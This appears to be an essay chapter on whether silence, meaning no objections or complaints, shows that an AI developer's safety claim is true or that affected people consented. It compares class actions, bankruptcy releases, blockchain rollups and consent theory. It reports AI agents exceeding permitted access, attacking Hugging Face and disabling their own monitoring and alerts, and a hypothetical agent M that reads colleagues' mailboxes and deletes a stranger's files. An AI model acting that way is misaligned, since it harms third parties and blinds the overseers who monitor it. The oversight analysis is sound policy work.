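The leading case on these silent members is Phillips Petroleum v Shutts (1985). A Kansas court had ruled on the claims of about 28,000 people for interest on late gas royalties, although fewer than 1,000 lived in Kansas. Phillips argued that the court had no power over people elsewhere who hadn't agreed to take part. The US Supreme Court held that they didn't have to opt in, as long as they had notice, a chance to appear in person or through a lawyer, a chance to opt out, and adequate representation, which means that the people who bring the case must protect the interests of those who don't. *Do Mandatory Monetary Settlement Classes Violate Due Process?* reads the decision as treating members who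 didn't opt out as having consented to the court's jurisdiction, and lists the trial court's oversight as a further protection.

The members' silence in Shutts was better evidence than usual. The average claim was only about $100, but 3,400 people, roughly one in ten of the original class, opted out. The court also excluded another 1,500 people whose notices couldn't be delivered, so their silence wasn't counted against them.

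### Agreement or inattention

Opt-outs on that scale are unusual. Eisenberg and Miller's *The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation* (2004) found that on average fewer than 1% of class members opted out and about 1% objected to settlements. In consumer cases, fewer than 0.2% opted out.

The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) used records of 149 settlements from seven companies that administer them. Where members had to file a claim to get any money, an average of about 4% of those notified did so, or 9% in the median case. Only 0.01% opted out and 0.0003% objected, so about 96% did nothing. Their silence is weak evidence that they approved of the settlement, since people who approved would probably have claimed their share. A settlement's defenders can still cite the low opt-out rate as evidence of near-universal approval.

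Many people who stay silent after receiving a settlement notice may not have understood it. In an online experiment by the US Federal Trade Commission, 49% of people who saw a sample email realised that it was about a settlement or refund, and 41% understood how to get the money. The participants were volunteers from an internet panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public.

The FTC's own refunds also suggest that people who do nothing often haven't chosen to give up the money. When the FTC mails checks to known customers, 67% cash them. When people have to apply, only 5% to 20% of potential claimants do. The cases differ, but evidently many people who would take the money don't fill in a form to get it. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group, reaches a similar conclusion from the high proportion of successful claimants who cash their checks. Its evidence is weaker, because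 anyone who has completed a claim form has already shown an interest.

Even a member who understands the notice and dislikes the settlement may have good reason to do nothing. The median settlement in the FTC's sample typically paid $69. Opting out would preserve her right to sue separately, but no lawyer would take a case for $69. *Due Process, Class Action Opt Outs, and the Right Not to Sue* argues that the usual reason for opt-out rights, giving each member her own "day in court", makes virtually no sense for such small claims.

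Low opt-out rates are therefore poor evidence of agreement. A silent member is protected by a representative with the same kind of claim, who negotiates for her, and by a judge, who reviews the terms. Once the settlement is final, she can rarely reopen it, though she may be able to argue that her representation was inadequate.

### Releases in bankruptcy

American judges have recently disagreed about the effect of silence in bankruptcy cases. Under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while a court considers its plan to deal with its debts. Many plans include a third-party release, in which creditors give up claims against someone other than the company, such as its owners or directors. In Purdue Pharma's plan, for example, the company's owners, the Sackler family, offered more than $4 billion in exchange for protection from lawsuits over the opioid epidemic (Cooley,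 2025).

In Harrington v Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in June 2024 that the Bankruptcy Code doesn't authorize a reorganization plan to release claims against non-debtors "without the consent of affected claimants", according to SCOTUSblog's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court expressed no view on what qualifies as consent. Companies have since asked courts to treat a creditor's failure to tick an opt-out box as consent.

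Before Purdue, Judge Craig Goldblatt treated a silent creditor like a defendant who ignores a lawsuit and loses by default. He changed his mind in *In re Smallhold, Inc* (2024), a mushroom grower's bankruptcy in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware. He reasoned that a court should grant by default only what it could grant after a contest, and after Purdue it can't impose a release on a creditor who objects. He imagined a driver who hits a parked car and writes to its owner that she must give up her claim in exchange for $100 unless she replies within ten days, and said no court would treat her silence as consent.

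Goldblatt still enforced the release against creditors who had voted for or against the plan and left the opt-out box blank, because voting after a prominent warning is an affirmative act. In a footnote, he admitted that calling the warning clear might be "too charitable", since a layperson wouldn't understand the legal language. A creditor who returned a ballot had therefore received the form but may not have known what she was giving up.

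In December 2025, Judge Denise Cote struck out the releases in the Brazilian airline GOL's bankruptcy plan, which the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York had approved. According to Cooley, Cote held that silence counts as acceptance only when someone has a duty to respond or has made an oral agreement at the time, and that GOL's creditors had no duty to return a form. She also rejected the comparison with class actions because GOL hadn't followed their safeguards. GOL appealed.

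Dechert's *Second Circuit To Address Opt-Out Third-Party Releases Post-Purdue* (2026) presents a ruling a month later, on another Brazilian airline, Azul, as reaching the opposite conclusion. The two rulings conflict less than that suggests, because Azul had changed its plan to bind only creditors who returned a ballot and didn't opt out. A Texas judge who had refused in an earlier case to treat silence alone as consent took the same middle position in the Alkegen bankruptcy, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Third-Party Releases* (2026).

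Other judges let silence alone bind creditors. In *In re Pat McGrath Cosmetics LLC* (Isicoff, 2026), Florida bankruptcy judge Laurel Isicoff approved a plan that counted an unreturned ballot as consent. She reasoned that bankruptcy law often gives effect to inaction. For example, if enough of the creditors who vote accept a plan, it also binds those in the same class who didn't vote. She treated clear notice and a real chance to decline as the test. Creditors had less than four weeks between the court's approval of the ballot and the voting deadline. She exempted those who had voted against the plan, even if they had left the opt-out box blank.

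In February 2026, Judge Lee Rosenthal also accepted opt-out releases in the bankruptcy of the Container Store, a retailer. Mondaq's *Silence Is Consent* explains that she relied on protections such as creditors' committees, judicial review, and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. But she wouldn't infer consent from the silence of people who would receive nothing under the plan. They would have to opt in, according to Mondaq's *Southern District Of Texas Clarifies Post-Purdue Course For Consensual Third-Party Releases*. That case is also under appeal.

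Isicoff's comparison with voting is weak, because a majority vote on what the company owes its creditors can bind even those who vote no. After Purdue, a release of claims against outsiders depends on each creditor's own consent. The comparison with class actions is better when someone represents the silent creditors. Cooley reports that in the bankruptcy of the Catholic diocese of Syracuse, the judge accepted opt-outs subject to the approval of a creditors' committee made up entirely of abuse survivors with the same type of claim.

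Opt-in and opt-out forms produce different results only for people who do nothing. Cooley says companies prefer opt-outs because many claimants won't bother to respond. Even the middle position may bind few people, since Lowenstein Sandler's *Opt-Out Or Opt-In* warns that typically only a small percentage of creditors vote.

### Optimistic rollups

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, each of which repeats the others' calculations. This is slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup does the calculations elsewhere and posts the results to the main blockchain, which accepts each result unless someone proves it false during a challenge window, usually about a week. The process runs roughly as follows:

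1. An operator processes a batch of transactions, publishes the underlying data, and posts a short fingerprint of everyone's new balances. It also puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone with the right software can repeat the calculation from the public data.
3. A checker who gets a different result can put down a deposit of her own and challenge the operator.
4. The two sides repeatedly halve the disputed calculation until they have isolated one step on which they disagree.
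5. The main blockchain performs that step and rules against whoever got it wrong. The loser forfeits the deposit, and the winner usually receives part of it.

Forty rounds of halving are enough to find the disputed step in a calculation of a trillion steps, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The main blockchain then has to perform only that step.

Users can safely stay silent as long as one honest checker is working. Dishonest checkers can't outvote her, however many there are, because a calculation settles the dispute. But she needs the data, enough money for the deposit, and a way to get her challenge recorded before the window closes. Once it closes, the main blockchain lets users withdraw money based on the result, and ordinarily nobody can get it back.

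A challenge window also needs a working way to challenge results. For more than two years before June 2024, OP Mainnet, one of the largest rollups, made users wait a week to withdraw money, even though outsiders had no working system for proving a result false. The lack of successful challenges in that period was therefore not evidence that the results were correct.

### The verifier's dilemma

Even when anyone can check, it may not be worth anyone's while. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015), in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, called this the verifier's dilemma. Suppose checking a result costs *c*, proving one false earns a reward *R*, and a fraction *f* of results are false. Checking pays only if

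*fR* > *c*.

If a check costs $1 and the reward for finding a false result is $10,000, checking pays only if more than one result in 10,000 is false. When operators are honest, a checker loses a dollar each time and eventually stops, and once nobody is checking, an operator can cheat without being caught.

Let *G* be what an operator gains from an undetected fraud, *B* the deposit it loses if caught, and *q* the chance that someone checks. Fraud pays if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qB*, which means that deterring it requires

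*q* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *B*).

If an operator could gain $10 million from fraud and would lose a $1 million deposit if caught, someone would have to check at least 91% of results to deter it. In the simplest model, with one operator and one checker, neither constant honesty nor constant fraud is stable. In equilibrium, the operator falsifies a fraction *f* = *c*/*R* of results, where *c* is the cost of a check and *R* is the reward for catching a fraud. The checker checks a fraction *q* = *G*/(*G* + *B*), where *G* is the gain and *B* is the deposit. With these figures and one result an hour, the operator would attempt a little under one fraud a year and have a 9% chance of getting away with each. A bigger reward would reduce the number of attempts. A bigger deposit that didn't increase the reward would only lead the checker to check less often. Adding more checkers may not help, since each can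 leave the work to the others.

The dilemma is less severe when people have other reasons to check. A cryptocurrency exchange that accepted a false result could lose its own money, so it may check every result even if it never earns a reward. Designers can also pay checkers a regular fee or plant false results to see whether the checkers notice them.

D could try to copy this system by publishing M's logs and offering $10,000 to anyone who found an overstep. If oversteps were rare and the logs took weeks to read, few people would bother, and each month without a successful claim would make the work look less worthwhile. D would also have to remove patients' details, which might hide the evidence. No calculation could settle an argument about whether a clerk had authorised M to open a colleague's mailbox.

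### What the stranger lacks

No rule binds the stranger with the web server to accept D's claim, so she keeps whatever right she has to sue after M damages her files. But until then she bears the risk without the protections in the last column, which these four procedures give to silent parties.

| | Who may object, and for how long | What they receive | Effect of silence | Reversal | What the stranger lacks |
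|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS amendments | Contracting governments, usually for two years | The text of the amendment | The amendment binds the silent government unless enough others object | Another amendment, or leaving the treaty | A government that takes part in the decision on her behalf |
| Class actions | Class members, for a median of 90 days in the FTC's sample | A notice of the settlement and of how to opt out or object | The member loses her own claim | An appeal by someone who objected, or rarely a later challenge to the representation | Notice, a representative with the same interests, and a judge who reviews the terms |
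| Bankruptcy releases | Creditors, for a few weeks | The plan and usually a form for opting out | Some courts enforce the release, while others require a returned ballot or express consent | An appeal | A form that protects her if she returns it, and a public watchdog who can object even if she doesn't |
| Optimistic rollups | In an open system, anyone with the software and a deposit, for about a week | All the data needed to repeat the calculation | The result becomes final | Ordinarily none | The data, a conclusive test of who is right, and a reward for whoever proves the claim false |

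## What the absence of a challenge shows

The stranger hasn't accepted D's claim, but the hospital may still treat the lack of complaints about M as evidence that the claim is true. Its procurement manager might reason that if M often broke into other people's computers, someone would have objected by now.

The absence of a challenge is good evidence that a claim is true only if false claims usually draw objections. To challenge a false claim, a person must have information about it, detect the error, have a way to object, and be willing to use it. If any of these is missing, people will be as silent about a false claim as about a true one.

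### What outsiders can read

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

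Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as fully as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the full text for five years. A reader may learn that D removed some test results for security reasons, but can't dispute those results without seeing them. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, so the hospital might read about an incident without learning whose model caused it.

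Even an attorney general can have trouble getting information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He later complained that OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and has notified the organisations affected.

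Both accounts could be accurate. The published reports contain a lot about Hugging Face, but Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. Outsiders who knew nothing about most of the incidents couldn't have objected to them.

Public registers can help, depending on what companies have to enter. The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as deciding who may receive public benefits. A provider can exempt a system from that category if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, so a mistaken or dishonest exemption could go unnoticed.

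In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems. The final amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the duty and called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, they removed two items from each entry: a short summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the member states where it is available. Both items appear in the copy of the earlier list in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

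The provider must still describe the system's purpose and name the exemption it relies on. If D sold M in the EU and claimed this exemption, a patients' group could learn that D considers M's task narrow and procedural, but not why. National authorities can ask for D's full assessment. The group could try to persuade one to do so, but without D's reasons it would have less to base its request on. The rules on which of the listed uses count as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so a lack of complaints about exemptions before then would reveal almost nothing.

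### Whether anyone would notice

Someone who has the relevant information may still miss the error. If the stranger finds files missing from her server, she may blame a failing disk or a human hacker. She might find an unfamiliar address in her logs, but nothing that connects it to M or to a hospital in another state.

OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations whose systems the agents affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Some of these organisations may not have known until OpenAI told them, so an organisation may never complain about an intrusion that the review misses.

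The developer can overlook things too. In early October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, the absence of alarms will become weaker evidence of good behaviour unless monitoring also improves.

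Errors in a rate are especially hard to detect from one site's records. D claims fewer than one overstep in 10,000 sessions. Suppose a hospital runs 5,000 sessions and notices two oversteps. That is four times the claimed maximum rate, but if M's true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, about 9% of hospitals running that many sessions would see two or more by chance. The hospital would have good reason to ask D about the oversteps, but it couldn't show that D's figure was wrong. Someone would need to pool the records of many hospitals, and D may be the only party that has them all. Even if D shared them, the verifier's dilemma would remain, since checking costs money and seldom pays.

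### Suing over a risk

To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing. She must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This makes it hard to challenge a risky product before it has harmed anyone.

In Clapper v Amnesty International USA (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared it would capture their conversations with people overseas. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they lacked standing, because a future injury must be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on several guesses, including that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law to do so, and that it would intercept conversations in which they took part. Because the surveillance was secret, they could not check whether these guesses were right.

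Some of the plaintiffs had already spent money on precautions, such as travelling to speak to people in person. The Court held that they couldn't create standing by paying to avoid a harm that might never come. It also rejected the argument that they should have standing because otherwise no one could sue.

TransUnion v Ramirez (2021) shows how much can depend on whether a risk has already caused harm. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked 8,185 people in the class as potential matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. During the period at issue, it sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, again 5–4, that only those 1,853 could claim damages over TransUnion's careless procedures, because no business had seen the alerts in the other 6,332 files. The Court added that it was hard to see how a risk could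 give standing to someone who didn't know about it.

Before M damages her files, the stranger is in much the same position as the 6,332. Her fear also rests on a chain of guesses: that a hospital will buy M, that M will search for a missing letter, and that the search will lead it to her server. A court could order D to stop if the risk to her were imminent and substantial, but she would struggle to prove such a risk without D's records. Once M has deleted her files, she has an injury and can sue.

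This doctrine keeps disputes that belong in a legislature out of the courts, and it spares defendants from suits over harms that never happen. But it also means that the absence of federal lawsuits when the hospital is deciding whether to buy M is poor evidence that M is safe.

State courts can set their own rules, but California's Unfair Competition Law generally lets private people sue only if they have lost money or property. To sue over a public nuisance, an activity that endangers the community as a whole, a private person must usually have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else.

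### The attorney general's suit

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can sue for it. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but they can't enforce the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. M's break-in to one small server would be far below that threshold.

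On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested these models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

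Accounts of the suit in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mention no claim under SB 53. This does not show that OpenAI complied with the Act, because Bonta may have preferred claims that are easier to prove, or he may lack the documents he would need for other claims.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, but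 an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

The suit shows that an official can challenge a developer's safety claims without waiting for a victim to sue. But it came four months after an attack that OpenAI had publicly admitted and newspapers around the world had covered. A prosecutor would be much less likely to hear about a single break-in to a small server, or to spend months on it. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so it doesn't assume it knows about every incident.

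### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The EU makes it easier to object. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the authority that supervises the system, even if they haven't suffered any harm. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it would probably supervise M. The amendments confirm that the Office can use its investigative powers after receiving an Article 85 complaint.

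The complaint still has to concern a breach of the Act. If M isn't a high-risk system, D has fewer duties to breach, and M could damage the stranger's server without D infringing any of them. The AI Office can also decide whether to investigate. When a national authority asks it to act, it must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. The provision on Article 85 complaints sets no such deadline.

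Article 89, which covers complaints about the developers of general-purpose models, is narrower. It gives only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, the right to complain. A company that used D's model in a scheduling product could complain, but the stranger and the hospital, which only uses M, could not. A downstream provider knows more about the model than either of them, but it may be reluctant to report D because it depends on D for access.

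If the AI Office closes formal proceedings without finding a breach, it has to publish that decision. Such a decision about M would give the hospital evidence in D's favour. If the office never opened proceedings, the hospital couldn't tell whether the office had received no complaints or had set ten aside.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know enough to recognise a false claim, and they can raise concerns internally without going to court. Whether they do so depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

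Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

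Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and hadn't managed to get the IT department to remove it. According to the researchers' open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told an executive.

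OpenAI gives a different account. It says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

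Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its investigation and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is evidence against that, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him.

The true reason for the dismissals matters less for interpreting employees' silence than what the remaining employees believe. In their letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI's communications had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If some employees now think that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, they may stay quiet even if OpenAI acted properly. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff written examples of what they may tell evaluators. As long as employees are unsure what they may say, Apollo and METR should be slow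 to treat a lack of complaints as reassuring.

Fear of losing money can have the same effect. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that 13 current and former AI workers, including former OpenAI employees, wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Shortly before the letter, Vox had revealed that OpenAI made some departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested equity. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from its exit documents. Until then, a former employee might have stayed silent only because she didn't want to lose her equity.

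### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

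METR isn't on that list of recipients. An engineer who tells her manager about a serious danger has stronger protection under SB 53 than one who tells an outside evaluator, even if the developer invited the evaluator in. The engineer at D who sees M reading colleagues' mailboxes probably can't rely on SB 53, because the danger is too small. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reported M's behaviour to a superior or a government agency and reasonably believed it was illegal. If the behaviour were unsafe but legal, she could have trouble finding any protection.

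The EU's whistleblower directive also covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. Laws like these make employees' silence somewhat more informative because they make speaking up less risky. Some risk remains, since an employee may wait years for a court to rule that she was wrongly dismissed, and other developers may hesitate to hire her in the meantime.

### How much silence should change a belief

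Let *p* be the probability that a reader gives to a claim before considering whether anyone has challenged it, and let *q* be the probability that someone would have challenged it if it were false. If nobody ever challenges true claims, the probability that the claim is true, given silence, is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

Suppose the hospital has read V's report and thinks D's claim is 80% likely to be true. All figures here are invented to illustrate the formula. If the claim is false, there is a 0.1 chance that D discloses the information needed to challenge it. Given that information, a particular outsider has a 0.5 chance of detecting the error. If she detects it, she has a 0.4 chance of having a way to object and, if she has one, a 0.5 chance of being willing to use it. Multiplying these four chances gives *q* = 0.01.

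Out of 1,000 claims like D's, 800 would be true and 200 false. The outsider would challenge two of the false ones and leave 998 claims unchallenged. Since 800 of those 998 are true, silence raises the hospital's confidence from 80% to only 80.2%. If *q* were 0.9, she would challenge 180 of the 200 false claims. Of the 820 claims left unchallenged, 800 would be true, so silence would raise the hospital's confidence to 97.6%.

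Because *q* is the product of the four figures, it can't be higher than the lowest of them. If D disclosed the relevant information only one time in ten, *q* would be at most 0.1, even with a perfect complaints procedure and complete protection for whistleblowers. Even with all four figures at 0.9, *q* would be about 0.66, and silence would raise the hospital's confidence to 92%.

The formula also assumes that nobody challenges a true claim, which isn't realistic. If *r* is the probability that someone would challenge the claim even though it is true, the formula becomes

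*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

Silence then supports the claim only if *q* is greater than *r*. Suppose developers with true claims publish so much more than those with false claims that 5% of true claims are mistakenly challenged, while only 1% of false claims are challenged at all. Silence would then *lower* the hospital's confidence slightly, from 80% to 79.3%.

For the same reason, comparing developers by the lawsuits against them would be risky. OpenAI published detailed reports on its agents' attack and was then sued. A developer whose agents had done similar things might not have been sued if it hadn't looked for such behavior or had told nobody about it.

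### A hundred possible challengers

D might answer that M has many potential critics, including researchers, journalists, customers and competitors. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with a 1% chance of challenging a false claim. If they act independently, the chance that none of them objects is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Silence from all 100 would raise the hospital's confidence to 91.6%, well above 80.2%.

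But the critics probably aren't independent, because most of them rely on what D discloses. Suppose, as before, that if the claim is false, D has a 0.1 chance of disclosing the necessary information. If D does, each critic has a 0.1 chance of objecting (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), so at least one of the 100 almost certainly will. If D doesn't, none of them can. A false claim therefore has about a 10% chance of being challenged, and adding another thousand critics would barely change that. Silence raises the hospital's confidence to only 81.6%.

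| Invented situation | Chance that a false claim draws a challenge | Confidence after silence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One outsider | 1% | 80.2% |
| 100 critics who all need the same disclosure | 10% | 81.6% |
| 100 independent critics | 63% | 91.6% |
| One outsider, with all four figures at 0.9 | 66% | 92.1% |
| A procedure that catches nine false claims in ten | 90% | 97.6% |

The hospital can often do better than these averages by finding out what D disclosed before it gives any weight to the lack of complaints. If D released the full logs and 100 capable critics examined them without objecting, the hospital could be very confident in the claim. If D released nothing, the critics' silence shouldn't change the hospital's confidence.

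### If it were false, would the hospital have heard?

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of inference in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). He argues that a person can reasonably rely on the silence of others only if someone covers the subject and is reliable at discovering and reporting the relevant facts. Enough time must also have passed for a report to appear, and the person must be likely to come across any report.

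These conditions help explain why silence can be good evidence about large events but poor evidence about small ones. After the attack on Hugging Face, journalists, evaluators and attorneys general were all looking for further incidents of similar size, so a procurement manager who follows the news could reasonably expect to hear about another one once someone had discovered it. But nobody regularly reports on smaller incidents, such as deleted files on small web servers.

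When a product is new, too little time may have passed for the absence of a challenge to show much. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of drawing a challenge each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. One month without a challenge would raise the hospital's confidence in the claim from 80% to only 80.8%, while a year without one would raise it to about 88%. But if D adds a web browser to M after eleven months, most of that year's evidence is about M without the browser.

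The hospital also has to be able to hear about a challenge. The stranger might complain to a regulator that keeps complaints confidential, or D might pay her for the damage on condition that she tells nobody. For the hospital's purposes, *q* is the chance that a false claim draws a challenge *and* the hospital learns about it. The hospital can improve its position by asking D to state in the sales contract whether D has received any complaints, including those it settled privately.

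### When silence can be read as agreement

Silence can also be evidence of what the silent person believes. In *Conversational Pressure* (2020), Goldberg argues that people in a conversation are normally entitled to expect that anyone who rejects an assertion will give some sign of it. Otherwise, the speaker and the other listeners could rely on something that the silent person thinks is false. This entitlement lapses if there is a better explanation for the silence.

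Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, disputes this default. In *Silence and Objecting* (2018), she points out that people often keep quiet for reasons unrelated to agreement, and that these reasons depend partly on their social position. A junior employee may risk much more by contradicting a director than the director would by contradicting her. Treating silence as agreement will therefore tend to misrepresent the views of people with the least power. In later work, Lackey argues that people have a duty to object to claims they think are false or unjustified, but she compares it to the duty to give to charity, which doesn't require giving on every occasion.

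The two views nearly agree once the circumstances are known. Suppose D's head of safety tells eight engineers in a meeting that M never leaves its permitted systems. They have all worked on M, they hear her clearly, and D promoted the last engineer who corrected her. If nobody objects, she can reasonably infer that they agree. If D had instead dismissed that engineer without explaining why, Goldberg's own exception would apply, and their silence would be weak evidence of what they think.

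Even sincere agreement among the eight engineers may add little evidence if they all get their information from the same dashboard, just as the 100 critics all rely on the same disclosure. If the dashboard misses most oversteps, all eight engineers will make the same mistake.

The stranger wasn't in the meeting. D never addressed its claim to her, so she has had no chance to reject it, and Goldberg's default doesn't cover her. Lackey's concern applies to her in an extreme form, because she lacks both the knowledge and the power to object. Her silence is therefore not evidence that she believes D's claim.

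The head of safety could get better evidence by privately asking each engineer to report any overstep she knows of, or to write that she knows of none. An engineer who is afraid might still lie, but she could no longer avoid the question by saying nothing. D can ask its customers the same thing in writing, but it can't ask everyone whose server M might reach, because it doesn't know who they are.

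## Whether silence can count as consent

Whether a claim is true and whether anyone has consented to a risk are separate questions. A patient who signs a form before an operation with a 2% death rate has consented to a real danger, and D's figures for M could be accurate without the stranger having agreed to let M near her server. So even if the silence around M were strong evidence for D's claim, D would need another argument to show that the silent people had consented to anything.

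Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. The philosopher Simmons defines it as giving someone "a special right to act" where normally only the consenter is free to act, according to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his 1976 article. The hospital can let M read its referral database because the hospital decides who may use it, but only the stranger can let M change files on her server.

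### Tacit consent from Locke to Simmons

John Locke (1689), in *Second Treatise of Government*, held that only a person's own consent could make him subject to a government. Few people had ever expressly agreed to one, so he argued that anyone who owns or enjoys anything within a country tacitly consents to its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts, even if he only lodges there for a week or travels on the highway.

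D could use this argument. The stranger connected her server to the public internet and benefits from it, so perhaps she tacitly accepted its risks, including AI agents.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), argued that tacit consent is possible only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice. People born under a government generally think they owe it obedience whatever they choose. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is also not free to leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. For Hume, the truest tacit consent to a government comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

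The stranger is more like the sleeper than like the foreigner. She may have connected her server before M existed, and her only sure way to avoid M is to take the server offline.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agrees that people sometimes consent by saying nothing. He imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the directors have given him the right to move the meeting and must attend at the new time. Simmons thinks silence can have this effect only under five conditions:

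1. It is clear that consent is at issue, and the silent person knows it.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
3. She can tell when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for her.

The first three conditions rule out misunderstandings. The fourth would fail if directors could object only by doing a back handspring, since their silence might just mean they couldn't do one. The fifth would fail if the chairman were also the local magistrate and sent objectors to prison. But a director who stays silent because she is nervous about contradicting the chairman has still consented.

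Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with other reasons people may have obligations. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, and someone who benefits from a government may owe it obedience out of fairness or gratitude, but neither has thereby consented. Similarly, the stranger may owe other internet users some care, such as keeping her server free of viruses, but that doesn't mean she has given M permission to enter it.

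### The argument from publication

D's argument from silence might run as follows:

1. D published V's attestation.
2. The people M might harm could have objected.
3. None of them objected.
4. Anyone who could object and doesn't object agrees.
5. Therefore, the people M might harm agreed.

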